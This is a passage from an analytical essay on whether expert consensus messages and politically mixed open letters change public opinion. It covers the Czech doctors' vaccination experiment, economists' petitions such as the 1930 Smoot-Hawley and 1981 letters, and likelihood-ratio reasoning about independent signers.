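People can agree with a survey question without acting on it. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022) tracked people's behavior for most of a year in *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*.

The study began with a short survey of doctors. In February 2021 the Czech Medical Chamber, which every doctor in the country must join, emailed it to the 70% of its members it could reach electronically. About a quarter replied, 9,650 in all. Of these, 89% trusted the approved vaccines, 90% had been vaccinated or intended to be, and 95% would recommend the vaccines to patients. Doctors who favored the vaccines may have been more likely to reply, but this can't have biased the results much, since 88% of Czech doctors later got vaccinated.

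The public had a very different impression. In a broadly representative sample of 2,101 adults, the average guess was that 61% of doctors trusted the vaccines and 57% wanted to be vaccinated. The most common guess for both was 50%. The researchers suspect that news reports created this impression by giving similar space to doctors on each side, but they could not test this.

On 15 March 2021 they randomly chose 1,050 of these people to learn the survey's results. This group read that the Chamber had asked almost 10,000 doctors from all over the country and that their views were similar across ages, sexes and regions. They then saw three charts, one each for trust, doctors' own vaccination and advice to patients, with a short written summary. The other 1,051 saw none of this. Both groups kept answering a regular survey about life in the pandemic, which asked in every round whether they had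 been vaccinated.

Two weeks later, people who had seen the charts estimated doctors' trust in the vaccine at 5 points higher than the control group did, and doctors' desire to get it at 6 points higher. The share who intended to get vaccinated themselves was about 3 points higher. Few could act on that yet because the government was still restricting eligibility, and only 9% of the sample had been vaccinated in March. As eligibility widened, a gap in actual vaccination opened between the groups. It reached 4 to 5 points by July, when any adult could get the vaccine. It was still about that size when the study ended in late November, even though 77% of the whole sample had been vaccinated by then and the country had been through government campaigns, restrictions on the unvaccinated and a severe new wave of infections.

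Some people might have falsely reported being vaccinated to please the researchers. To check, Bartoš and colleagues had a different survey company ask the same panel about vaccination, and only two people contradicted their earlier answer. The researchers also asked for details from the official vaccination certificate, and people who had seen the charts were just as able and willing to supply them as people who had not.

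The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. By chance, people in the charts group started out slightly less vaccinated and slightly more pessimistic about doctors. The gain was 3.5 points with the adjustments the researchers had planned in advance, and 4.4 points after also adjusting for these differences. Given the margins of error for both estimates, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 7.5 points. This is also one experiment in one country, and most participants probably read the charts properly, which few people would do with a poster or a leaflet.

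Even so, it is stronger evidence than anything in the climate studies, because the researchers randomised the message and measured the resulting behaviour instead of relying on a chain of correlations.

### Why vaccination moved and climate policy hardly did

Part of the contrast comes from the units. A yes-or-no outcome on which about 72% say yes has a standard deviation of about 45 points, so a gain of 4 points is an effect size of about 0.09. This matches the effect on support for climate action among the 6,301 Americans. The Czech result is impressive because the outcome was a real decision and the effect lasted for months, while the American researchers measured opinions within the same survey.

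It also helps to explain the Polish results. Detecting an effect of 0.09 reliably takes around 2,000 people per group, and the Polish experiments had about 180 to 270. They rule out a large effect on attitudes, but they could easily have missed one the size of the Czech effect.

*Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, an older American experiment, reports an effect of 0.44 on support for vaccines, several times the figures above. Van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach showed 163 people a pie chart stating that 90% of medical scientists agree that vaccines are safe, that parents should be required to vaccinate their children, or both. Average support rose from 5.66 to 6.21 on a seven-point scale, and belief in a link between vaccines and autism fell from 3.07 to 2.15. But the control group was very small, so the gain in support could be anything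 from almost nothing to a full point. The participants came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks and answered straight after seeing the chart. The study did not follow them up or measure whether they vaccinated anyone.

Bartoš and colleagues expect such messages to work better where people underestimate doctors' support more. This fits their own data, in which the gain came from people who had guessed too low, but it does not explain the differences between studies. Czech adults underestimated doctors' trust by about 28 points, the Americans in the 2015 climate experiment were 30 points too low, and the Poles in the second vaccine experiment were about 30 points below the figure they were given. The 2015 vaccine study reported the biggest gain in support, yet its control group was only 6 points below the 90% on the chart.

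Timing probably mattered more. The Czech participants saw the charts when the vaccines were new and few people had faced the choice of whether to get one. The Polish experiments ran in December 2021 and June 2022, after the vaccines had been freely available for months. People who were still unvaccinated in the second experiment rated their intention to get a first dose at 1.55 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most had firmly decided against it. The Polish researchers point to a July 2021 experiment by Białek and colleagues, in which a consensus message had a small positive effect on people who did not already think that experts agreed. Climate change has been a political dispute for decades, so a climate message resembles the Polish case more than the Czech one.

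Trust in doctors may have helped too, although Czech trust in them is only about average among 29 countries. The charts came from a body that every doctor belongs to, and they showed what doctors had chosen for themselves. A reader who suspects that experts say what they are paid to say has less reason to doubt them when they take the vaccine. The Polish message cited "medical scientists", a more distant group, and 18% of participants in the first Polish experiment did not find the message credible. No study here varied only the messenger, so trust is a plausible explanation that has not been directly tested.

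The other difference is who makes the decision. Someone who learns that nine doctors in ten want a vaccine can book one for free, and has then done everything the message implied. Someone who learns that 97% of climate scientists agree about the cause of warming still has to decide whether a carbon tax is fair, whether it would work and whether other countries would follow, and can't settle any of these from the scientists' agreement on the cause. If four more people in every hundred get vaccinated, those four are better protected whatever anyone else does, but if four more in every hundred favour a carbon tax, nothing changes until a legislature passes one.

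## Economists: public response and the record of their letters

Economists agree on many policy questions, but the American public often takes the opposite view, and telling people what economists think changes few minds. Economists also sign open letters more often than almost any other profession, so there is a long record of what governments did afterward.

### A gap of 35 points

In 2012 the American public radio programme *Planet Money* asked a few economists with different political views which policies they all supported, and turned the answers into the platform of a fake presidential candidate. The platform got no support in focus groups. In *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) examined whether this result was specific to the policies chosen.

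They took 19 questions from the University of Chicago business school's regular poll of 41 economists at elite US universities, a panel that includes Democrats, Republicans and independents. They simplified the wording and put the questions to representative samples of about 1,000 American households between December 2011 and December 2012. On average, the share of economists who agreed with a statement differed from the share of the public who did by 35 percentage points. The gap was 5 points on school vouchers and 70 points on whether a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy standards for cars.

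Political differences explain little of the gap between the economists and the public. The economists leaned further left than the public and trusted markets more, but when the researchers compared them only with Democrats who trusted markets, the gap was still 30 points. It also tended to be widest on questions where the economists agreed with one another most, though 19 questions are too few to be sure of this.

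If people disagree with economists only because they have never heard the economists' view, telling them that view should reduce the disagreement. On three questions, the researchers began the statement with "Nearly all economic experts agree that" in one wave of the survey and left that phrase out in another.

| Statement | Economists who agreed | Public, not told | Public, told | Effect size (d) |
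|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than car standards | 93% | 23% | 26% | 0.07 |
| The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) made Americans better off on average | 95% | 46% | 51% | 0.10 |
| Stock prices are hard to predict | 100% | 55% | 42% | −0.26 |

These effect sizes use standard deviations of about 43 points for the carbon tax and 50 for the other two questions. Sapienza and Zingales concluded that the information made little difference. Gains of 3 and 5 points are tiny compared with the gaps of 70 and 48 points between economists and the public. As effect sizes, though, they are about as large as the gains in belief from climate messages, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.12 standard deviations. Economists may look unusually unpersuasive mainly because their views start so far from the public's.

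With about 1,000 people in each wave, chance alone could produce a 4-point difference, so the carbon tax result may not reflect a real difference. The waves also took place at different times, and news in between could have shifted answers. The 13-point fall on stock prices is too large to be due to chance and has no obvious explanation.

The researchers then looked into why people preferred car standards. 70% expected the standards to raise car prices, so ignorance of the costs was not the reason. Only 17% of people who favoured standards said they would change their minds if the government promised to offset a gasoline tax by cutting their other taxes. Asked why not, 51% said they did not trust the government to return the money, and 14% said they did not trust experts. Economists who recommend a carbon tax usually assume the government will refund the money, which much of the public doubts.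 Adding signers from the other political camp would not settle that doubt, because it is about the government.

About ten years later, the Economics Observatory, a British website that explains economic research, ran a small repeat, comparing the Chicago panel with 100 members of the public on ten newer statements. The average gap was 25 points, but this smaller figure doesn't show that the gap has narrowed, because the questions were different. Among people with an opinion, 80% of the public and 7% of the economists agreed that a ban on excessive prices during market shocks would serve the US economy well. People who rated their own knowledge of economics highly were no closer to the economists than anyone else. *The People and the Experts*, which compared more than 2,000 Americans with the same panel, linked low economic knowledge to political, ideological and religious views that conflict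 with what economists think.

### Economists against a sample of the public

Johnston and Ballard (2016), in *Economists and public opinion*, told Americans how economists' opinions were distributed on five policy issues, including the gold standard and high-skilled immigration. Respondents' opinions changed by a small to moderate amount. Attributing the same consensus to a generic sample of people changed their opinions more than attributing it to economists did.

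This result is worse for experts than any in the climate research. It suggests that much of the effect of a consensus message may come from learning that many people agree, and that the word "economist" may add nothing or even slightly reduce the effect. Low trust may be part of the reason. The Tech's *Trust in economists* (2015), an opinion piece in MIT's student newspaper, reports from the same research that fewer than 1% of the public trusted economists "a great deal" and 59% had any confidence in them. For medicine, it gives figures of 17% and 97% from a different survey.

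Johnston and Ballard also found that opinions changed less on symbolic issues, which people connect with their political identity, than on technical ones, where people have less reason to defend their existing views. On the symbolic issues, people adjusted their trust in economists to suit the opinions they already held. Someone who dislikes the economists' verdict on trade with China, for example, can decide that economists aren't trustworthy instead of reconsidering trade.

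Meyers (2019), in *Inducing Feelings of Ignorance Makes People More Receptive to Expert (economist) Opinion*, repeated the comparison with 204 Americans recruited online. Participants rated their agreement with a statement that trade with China makes most Americans better off, saw how either professional economists or members of the public had answered, and then rated their agreement again. Agreement rose in both groups, with no detectable difference between them. A sample of this size could easily miss a small advantage for economists, but a larger study in the same thesis, covering five issues, also found none.

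Meyers described both the economists and the members of the public as having varying political preferences. Readers of a politically mixed letter learn much the same about its signers. No group saw economists from a single political camp, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of this description. Economists who disagreed about politics but agreed about trade were not noticeably more persuasive than ordinary people who did the same.

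Meyers did find a way to get people to give economists more weight. People often think they understand how things work until they have to explain them in detail. After trying and failing to give such an explanation, participants revised their beliefs more towards economists than towards the public, even if they had been explaining something unrelated to the issue, such as how a toilet works. In two of the studies pooled together, revision towards experts rather than the public was more than twice as strong among people who had done this exercise. Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020) later published the finding in a journal. It is of little practical use to someone organising a letter, since newspaper readers won't do the exercise before reading it.

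### Would people bet on the experts?

People may ignore economists because they suspect their motives or doubt their competence. Agranov, Elliott and Ortoleva (2024) removed the first reason in *I know best*, a Cambridge working paper. In November 2020, 3,000 Americans predicted whether the next unemployment and inflation figures would each be higher or lower than the last. Correct predictions could earn them $10. The researchers then asked participants whether they would change their answer if at least 90% of a group of economists had predicted the opposite. These economists worked at the Federal Reserve, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank or the Bank of England, and were making the same bet, so they had no reason to mislead anyone.

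Only 24% of participants would follow the economists on unemployment, and 34% on inflation. Other participants were asked whether they would follow a majority of survey respondents of about their own age, and 14% to 16% said they would. Lowering the majority from at least 90% to 60% made little difference for either economists or peers.

These answers are hard to justify if the goal is to win $10. Someone who is 70% sure of their prediction should switch if they think a near-unanimous group of economists is right more than 70% of the time. Most people refused to switch, including many who had little confidence in their own answer. Agranov and colleagues conclude that people see little useful information in economists' forecasts.

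Some people may have refused to switch out of inertia rather than distrust, since they had already given an answer, the question was hypothetical, and only one participant in ten had a chance of winning the $10. The peer groups help to separate the two explanations. If about 15% of people will switch their answer no matter whose opinion they are shown, then the economists' expertise persuaded another 9% on unemployment and 19% on inflation.

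These figures can be compared with the other experiments by assuming a public split evenly between the two predictions. If 24% of those who disagree with the economists switch, the economists' side grows from 50% to 62%, an effect size of 0.24. Switching for peers would have produced about 0.15 of that, which leaves about 0.09 for expertise. The corresponding figure for inflation is about 0.19. The 24% switching rate, though it looks low as a measure of trust, is therefore consistent with the small effects found elsewhere, and forecasts are probably easier to change than opinions about policy.

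In late 2020, unemployment was part of the political argument over Donald Trump's record, while inflation had been low for years and few people discussed it. The difference between 24% and 34% is therefore consistent with Johnston and Ballard's finding that experts do better on technical questions. Among young, highly educated people who leaned Democratic, 40% followed the economists on unemployment, compared with 12% of older, less educated people who leaned Republican. These groups differ in age, education and party, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to party.

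A politically mixed list of economists would be a good remedy if people doubted economists mainly because of their politics, but it does little for a reader who thinks that economists of every party failed to see the 2008 financial crisis coming. Agranov and colleagues found widespread doubt even when the economists had nothing to gain by misleading people, which suggests that people doubted their competence. Similarly, Orchinik and colleagues found that climate scientists' perceived skill mattered more to belief than their perceived bias. The IMF's *Reclaiming a Policy Role for Economists* (2025) names the 2008 crisis as one cause of lost trust in the profession, along with political polarisation.

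### Economists seldom sign with their opponents

Most economists' letters come from one side or the other. Hedengren, Klein and Milton (2010), in *Economist Petitions*, collected 35 American petitions from 1994 to 2009, with 10,792 signatures from 6,030 people. They classed 15 as increasing economic liberty, such as petitions against trade barriers, and 13 as reducing it, such as petitions for a higher minimum wage. The other seven fit neither group.

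Hardly any frequent signers supported both kinds of petition. According to a summary on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, 589 economists signed at least three petitions of the first kind and 230 signed at least three of the second. Only one person did both. Together, the 63 economists who signed most often for economic liberty signed those petitions 564 times and the opposing ones five times. The labels reflect the researchers' own sympathies, but neutral names would not change the counts.

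Beyer and Pühringer (2019), in *Divided we stand*, grouped petitions by their shared signers, which avoided having to judge what each petition meant. They gathered 68 policy petitions and nine letters for or against presidential candidates from 2008 to 2017, with 6,458 signers in all, and treated two petitions as close if the same people had signed both. When they dropped people who had signed only one of the policy petitions, an algorithm sorted the petitions into a conservative group of 22, a liberal group of 27 and a group of 19 in between. Among the 631 economists who had signed at least five petitions, the middle group disappeared.

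The middle group matters most for anyone hoping to recruit a mixed list. It included petitions on international trade, carbon pricing and immigration, some of which shared signers with one or both of the partisan groups. The largest, a 2017 letter on the benefits of immigration, had 1,469 signers, more than half of whom had signed nothing else in the collection. Prizewinners were also unusually common there. Of 40 economists who had signed at least two petitions and had either won a Nobel prize or a leading American medal or served as president of the American Economic Association, 30 belonged to the middle group.

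The two camps hardly overlapped on tax and spending. In 2014, 602 people signed a petition to raise the federal minimum wage to $10.10 an hour, and 505 signed one against an increase. A voter who saw both would learn little more than that economists disagree.

Yet surveys show economists agreeing widely. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, analysed the Chicago panel's answers to 80 questions. Only 6% of answers contradicted the majority view, and on 32 questions nobody contradicted it. Economists disagreed less on questions with a lot of published research, and their disagreements did not follow age, university or any visible division between left and right. The 6% figure somewhat understates disagreement because it counts "uncertain" as consistent with the majority. If "uncertain" counts as a separate answer, 30% of responses differed from the most common one. Beyer and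 Pühringer also cite a later reanalysis of the same panel that found a left-right pattern despite the overall agreement.

The surveys and the petitions can both be right, because they cover different people and different questions. Economists who sign many petitions are probably more political than their colleagues. The panel answers whatever the business school asks, whereas organisers have little reason to write a petition unless its subject is disputed. The questions also differ in kind. Of the Chicago economists, 92% agreed that the 2009 stimulus package had lowered unemployment, but only 53% agreed that its benefits exceeded its costs. Petition signers nearly always endorse a judgment of the second kind, which depends partly on values.

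Politics may influence what economists find, even on factual questions. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) estimated economists' political leanings and compared them with the results those economists published on subjects such as the minimum wage and job training. Economists they predicted to be on the left tended to report results that favoured intervention, while those predicted to be on the right tended to report the opposite. The researchers could not rule out every other explanation for this correlation.

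In December 2019 the *Financial Times* published a letter from economists about the British Labour Party's spending plans and pointed out their political leaning. A London School of Economics blog post (LSE, 2019) complained that nobody would demand the same of doctors commenting on health spending. Given how economists sign petitions, their politics are useful information for a reader. A joint letter from known opponents can also be useful, because the way economists sign petitions makes such letters rare.

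### The 1930 tariff petition and its successors

Famous letters are a biased sample. Organisers usually write when a government is about to do something they oppose, so many letters will fail whatever their merits. Letters that helped a government do what it already intended are easily forgotten. Letters are also a small part of economists' influence. Work in Progress' *The influence of economists on public policy* (2015) points to the economics that future officials learn in public policy and law schools, which shapes how they think about education or the environment.

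In May 1930, 1,028 American economists asked Congress to reject the Smoot-Hawley tariff bill, which would raise taxes on hundreds of imported goods, and asked President Herbert Hoover to veto it if it passed. They argued that higher tariffs would raise prices, protect inefficient producers and hurt farmers and exporters. *American Tariff*, a contemporary newspaper report, counted signers from 179 colleges in 46 of the 48 states. *The Tariff Bill* (1930), an editorial in the Swedish-language newspaper Svenska Tribunen-Nyheter, cited the signers' political mix in their favor, noting that they included "Republicans and Democrats, conservatives and liberals" and could not fairly be accused of selfish motives.

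Time's *The Tariff* describes others who wanted a veto, including importers, Hoover's political opponents and big industrialists, who feared that foreign customers would stop buying American goods. The Senate passed the final bill by only 44 votes to 42, and Hoover signed it on 17 June.

Both the timing and the politics were unfavorable to the economists. The House of Representatives had passed its version a year before they wrote. According to *The Hawley-Smoot Tariff*, a history of the bill, the Republicans had promised in their 1928 platform to revise tariffs for the benefit of American industry. O'Brien, an economic historian, writes that they then won large majorities in Congress and drew much of their support from manufacturers who believed that tariffs helped them. The Senate vote was close enough that the bill could have failed, but a large and politically mixed list of signers did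 not change the last two votes needed to defeat it. Nobody can tell whether the list changed any other votes.

Economists have since sent similar letters several times, with similar results. In its May 2018 *Open letter to President Trump and Congress* (2018), the National Taxpayers Union recalled the 1930 petition and urged the government not to repeat the mistake. The organisation campaigns for lower government spending, but Prothom Alo's *US economists urge Trump not to revive protectionist mistakes of 1930s* reports that the signers included 15 Nobel laureates and economic advisers to two Republican and two Democratic presidents. Trump kept his tariffs on steel and aluminium and imposed new ones on Chinese goods that year.

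When Trump returned to office in 2025 with plans for much broader tariffs, Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Larry Summers, Treasury secretary under Bill Clinton, drafted another letter and invited economists to sign. It stressed that the signers disagreed about many things but all opposed tariffs. The Economist Writing Every Day post *Anti-Tariff Declaration* reports that another text drew more signatures than the 1930 petition. In April, Trump announced tariffs on imports from most of the world.

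Opposition to tariffs is probably the easiest cause for which to assemble a politically mixed list of economists. Mises Wire reports a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 47% of the public and none of the economists supported Trump's proposal for a 20% tariff on all imports. Objections from economists of both parties gave his voters little reason to drop the proposal, which he had campaigned on. Without a one-sided letter from the same month for comparison, these letters can't show that mixing signers is useless, but they do show that it is not enough when a leader has already promised the policy to supporters who like it.

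### The 364 economists of 1981

In March 1981, with Britain in a deep recession, Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government raised taxes to reduce its borrowing. The chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, left income tax allowances unchanged despite high inflation, so people paid tax on more of their income. Frank Hahn and Robert Neild, two Cambridge economists, circulated a statement of protest to university economics departments, and *The Times* published it on 30 March with 364 signatories.

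The signers declared that the government's policy had no basis in economic theory, that it would deepen the depression and that alternatives existed. They asked the government to reject monetarism, the doctrine that controlling the money supply controls inflation, and to consider urgently which alternative was best. They did not name one, so Keynesians who disagreed about the remedy could all sign, but a minister who was persuaded would not have known which policy to adopt.

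The signatories included 76 present or former professors, most of the government's chief economic advisers since the war and Mervyn King, who later became governor of the Bank of England. The organisers did not present the list as politically balanced, and they were attacking the governing party's central economic policy. When the leader of the opposition, Michael Foot, challenged Thatcher to name two economists who agreed with her, she named Alan Walters, her own adviser, and Patrick Minford.

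The government kept the budget. Output began to grow again within months, but unemployment passed three million in early 1982 and stayed high for years. Thatcher's defenders have cited the letter ever since as proof that hundreds of experts can be wrong, and they have a point about its prediction that the depression would deepen. The signers' defenders reply that recovery was slow and might have come sooner with a looser budget, though the second claim can't be tested.

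The letter failed to persuade Thatcher's government, the only audience that could have acted on it. Thatcher had built her reputation on refusing to change course, and her supporters probably saw resisting the academic establishment as a sign of strength. A more politically mixed list of signers would have been harder to dismiss in that way, though there is no evidence that it would have altered the budget. The signers also took a risk that most climate messages avoid by making a short-term forecast that anyone could check. When output recovered, they lost credibility, even though part of their criticism may have been right.

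### Carbon dividends in 2019

The *Economists' Statement on Carbon Dividends* appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* in January 2019. Its organiser, the Climate Leadership Council, was promoting a plan by two Republican former secretaries of state, James Baker and George Shultz. The signers asked for a carbon tax that would rise every year until the country met its emissions goals. The government would return all the revenue to Americans in equal payments, charge imports for their carbon content and drop regulations that the tax made unnecessary.

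The statement proposed a compromise. Conservatives would get fewer regulations and no increase in the size of government, and progressives would get a rising price on pollution and payments that favoured poorer households. The list of signers was unusually eminent and carefully balanced. The first signers included Nobel laureates, presidential advisers and all four living former chairs of the Federal Reserve, and more than 3,500 economists eventually signed.

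Congress has not passed a carbon tax. In January 2019, the month the economists' statement on carbon dividends appeared, Ted Deutch, a Democrat, introduced a similar bill in the House with one Republican co-sponsor. It never reached a vote. Janet Yellen, a former Federal Reserve chair who had signed the statement, became Treasury secretary in January 2021. The climate law that Congress passed in 2022 relied mainly on subsidies, and no Republican voted for it.

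Sapienza and Zingales's survey suggests why the public did not press for anything else. In 2012 fewer than a quarter of Americans preferred a carbon tax to car standards, and telling people that experts agreed raised that share by only about three points. Many of those who favoured standards did not trust the government to return the tax revenue. Equal payments to everyone are easier to see than a cut in other taxes, so the 2019 plan may have been easier to trust. But the political balance of its signers was not evidence that a future Congress would keep making the payments.

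The signers' party ties may also have mattered less than they seemed to. The Republicans on the list were mostly former officials and academics, and a Republican senator in 2019 had more to fear from the voters who choose the party's candidates in primaries than from Alan Greenspan's disapproval. A list of economists can be balanced between the parties and still include almost nobody whose support matters to the legislators voting on a policy.

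## Why a politically mixed list could be stronger evidence

A signature is better evidence when the expert had political reasons to refuse than when the expert's politics already favoured the statement. This is the basis for premise 3, that a mixed list persuades more than a one-sided one. The reasoning is sound, but the result depends on how the organiser found the signers, how much the text commits them to and whether readers notice either.

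### What a signature is worth

The *likelihood ratio* of a signature is the chance that the expert would sign if the claim were true, divided by the chance if it were false. If the expert is equally likely to sign either way, the ratio is 1 and the signature carries no information. A reader can update an existing opinion by taking the odds of the claim (the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false) and multiplying them by each signer's ratio. This works only if the signers decided independently.

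Suppose a letter states that a common pesticide causes cancer, and a reader thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false, which is odds of 1. Experts who favour stricter regulation would each sign with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.5 if it were false, a ratio of 1.6. Experts who dislike regulation would be more reluctant, each signing with probability 0.4 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false, a ratio of 4. These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

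| Independent signers | Combined ratio | Reader's confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| One sympathetic | 1.6 | 62% |
| Two sympathetic | 2.56 | 72% |
| One reluctant | 4 | 80% |
| One of each | 6.4 | 86% |
| Two reluctant | 16 | 94% |

A reluctant expert is less likely to endorse a claim, whether it is true or false. Their signature is stronger evidence because they would so rarely endorse a false claim.

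In the last row, two reluctant signers are stronger evidence than one reluctant and one sympathetic signer, so on this reasoning the ideal list would consist entirely of people who would prefer the claim to be false. A mixed list is better than a sympathetic one only because it includes some of those people, not because it is balanced. Which camp is reluctant depends on the claim. If the question isn't politically charged, neither camp is reluctant, and readers can't infer from the signers' politics how hard it was to get them to sign.

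Refusals are also evidence, though readers rarely learn who refused. If a sympathetic expert declines to sign, the reader's confidence should fall from 50% to 29%, but if a reluctant expert declines, it should fall only to 40%.

### Surprising advice and opposing biases

The political scientist Randall Calvert's 1985 model of how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice implies that a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one, because the biased adviser's unexpected opposition may change a decision when a neutral adviser's would not. Suppose a minister is 85% sure that a proposed dam is a good idea and will build it unless that figure drops below 50%. A neutral adviser recommends 80% of good dams and 20% of bad ones. If this adviser says no, the minister's confidence falls to 59% and the dam goes ahead. An engineer who loves dams recommends 95% of the good ones and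 60% of the bad ones. If the engineer says no, the minister's confidence falls to 41% and the minister cancels the project.

Marissa Myers's *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998) applied this argument to foreign policy, where a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can warn leaders about a mistake they would later have to answer for. Voters may reason about politicians in the same way. *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) models voters who know less than the government about the state of the world and are unsure of the government's ideology. Under some conditions in the model, a party's electoral prospects improve as its policy becomes less typical of the party. Voters can take a hawk's peace proposal as a sign that peace is a good idea, whereas a dove might have proposed peace even if it were a bad idea.

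These arguments are about one surprising adviser. Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) comes closer to a mixed list, because its decision maker consults two experts in turn. Consulting the second expert always helps if the two have opposite biases, and never helps if they are biased in the same direction. An expert who wants more spending has a motive to exaggerate the need for it. An opponent of the spending has a motive to correct the exaggeration, while a colleague who also wants more spending has little. Letting opposed experts rebut each other can bring out everything they know.

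A joint letter doesn't include a rebuttal. The signers agree on one text, and readers rarely see what they argued about while drafting it. One exception is Hermann Muller's footnote to the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which set out his reservations.

In other models, a different choice of advisers works best. In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, someone who can't do a task must hand it to one of two biased and imperfectly informed experts, and does better when their biases are equal than when they are opposite. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) consider a leader who can consult an adviser with similar politics, a better-informed adviser with a stronger bias, or both. The leader sometimes does best by consulting only the better-informed adviser, who would be less truthful if the like-minded one were consulted too. If the better-informed adviser's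 bias is strong enough, the leader does better consulting only the like-minded one. The reader of a letter is most like Krishna and Morgan's decision maker, because the reader hears from both sides and chooses between claims, not experts. But in all these models the advisers are trying to influence one person who knows their biases, and few readers know much about a letter's signers.

### Newspapers that endorse the unexpected candidate

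Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, tested whether voters give surprising endorsements more weight. They used daily surveys from the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections that recorded which newspaper each of 32,014 people read most. Newspapers published their endorsements on different dates, so the researchers could compare a paper's readers before its endorsement with similar readers of the same paper afterwards.

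Chiang and Knight estimated how likely each newspaper was to endorse the Democrat from its ownership and from how its readers planned to vote before the endorsement. In 2000 *The New York Times* had a 90% chance of endorsing Al Gore, and the *Dallas Morning News* only 17%. Both endorsed as expected, and the researchers estimate that each persuaded less than 1% of its readers to switch. The *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* made surprising endorsements and persuaded about 3%. When the researchers treated all endorsements alike, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* (Chiang and Knight 2011) reached the same conclusion.

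The figures for individual papers, including the one in Denver, are estimates from a fitted model, not counts of votes. The result was less certain when the researchers allowed opinion to drift differently among each paper's readers, and it was no longer statistically significant when they judged a paper's slant from everyone living in its market. However, the effect was stronger among readers who called themselves moderate, which helps answer the objection that expected endorsements fail only because a partisan paper's readers have already made up their minds.

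This is good evidence that voters discount predictable advice, but it supports only half of the case for a mixed list. People tend to read newspapers that share their politics, so a surprising endorsement usually comes from their own side. Similarly, for a conservative reading a mixed letter about the pesticide, the conservative signers are the surprising ones. The study gives no reason to think that the progressive signers would add anything for that reader.

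### Signers who are not independent

The table's figures are calculated as if each signer decided independently. Suppose instead that the two sympathetic experts share a bias, for example because they belong to the same campaigning network, and the second signs whatever the first signs. The second signature then adds no evidence, and the reader's confidence should stay at 62% instead of rising to 72%. The mixed pair's advantage over the sympathetic pair widens from about 15 percentage points to about 25.

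In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gives the general rule that a second expert's agreement adds evidence for a claim only if that expert is likelier to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. If the second expert is equally likely to agree either way, the agreement is worthless as evidence, whether that chance is 80% or 40%. A partly independent expert adds some evidence. If the second sympathetic expert would follow the first 90% of the time when the claim is true and 75% when it is false, the second signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and the pair raises the reader's confidence in the claim to 66%.

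David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's rule is not generally true and that its formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, defends a similar rule against an objection from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. She points out that a student who copies a classmate's answer may first have judged the classmate reliable, and that learning this should raise an onlooker's confidence in the answer. Barnett agrees, but says that the extra evidence comes from the student's judgment of the classmate. An expert who signs a letter out of trust in its famous first signer therefore gives the reader evidence about that person's reputation but no new evidence about pesticides.

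Barnett's test is whether somebody who knew how the experts work could have predicted their agreement. He imagines millions of people who judge the sex of chickens by the same method, which is right 90% of the time, and who never misapply it. Their agreement about a chicken is no stronger evidence than one person's verdict, because they would all make the same mistake, even though they haven't copied each other and may never have met.

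Experts who differ in politics but share a profession may also share its mistakes. A progressive and a conservative economist may have learned the same models, and if those models are wrong, both economists are wrong despite their political differences. A shared employer or funder can have the same effect. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. If a pesticide manufacturer's competitor employed both signers of the letter, the conservative might be as willing to sign as the progressive. Each signature would then have a ratio of 1.6, but the second would add no evidence, so the mixed pair would support a probability of 62%, the same as one sympathetic signer.

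Mixing signers' politics therefore guards only against political bias. Goldman adds that outsiders find it especially hard to detect a bias common to a whole discipline, because the other experts they might consult have it too.

### Do readers notice?

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, asked whether people discount sources that merely repeat each other. In their first experiment, 240 Americans read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and a pessimistic article that cited a fifth. Another group read the same five articles, except that all the optimistic ones cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side.

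People who read about four independent optimists were 15 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, that the economy would improve than people who read one article on each side. People who read four articles citing the same optimist were 13 points more confident. Readers noticed the repetition, since they could pick out the experts' names afterwards, but it hardly affected their judgment. Results were similar when the articles were student essays and when people had to name the sources before giving their opinion.

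In another version, half the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources would be more believable. Even among them, articles with separate sources raised confidence by 20 points and articles with a shared source by 14, a difference that could be due to chance. But these subgroups had only about 40 people each, so a real difference of 6 points could easily have gone undetected.

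People did far better with a story about a bear on a school campus. Several students who had each seen the bear raised confidence by 23 points, while several reports that all came from one student raised it by only 4. It is obvious that several reports from one witness amount to a single sighting. It is much harder to judge whether economists share a blind spot, and most expert statements concern questions of that kind.

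*How Convincing Is a Crowd?* reports a similar result from 78 Americans who each judged 60 real claims on an imitation social media site. Most gave agreement the same weight whether or not the people who agreed had formed their opinions independently, though some gave independent agreement more weight.

These findings make a mixed list look less useful for persuading people, but they don't make it weaker evidence. A reader who ignores shared sources will count two signers from one campaigning network as two separate opinions, and so will become 72% confident when 62% is warranted. With such readers, a mixed list loses the persuasive advantage that comes from independence. It can still persuade through surprise, when someone signs against their usual politics. Knight and Chiang's voters did seem to notice this kind of surprise, but people who read a newspaper every day know its politics. Open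 letters usually print signers' job titles and seldom their politics, and a reader who doesn't know that the third signer is a lifelong opponent of regulation can't be surprised by the signature.

### Vague texts and broad lists

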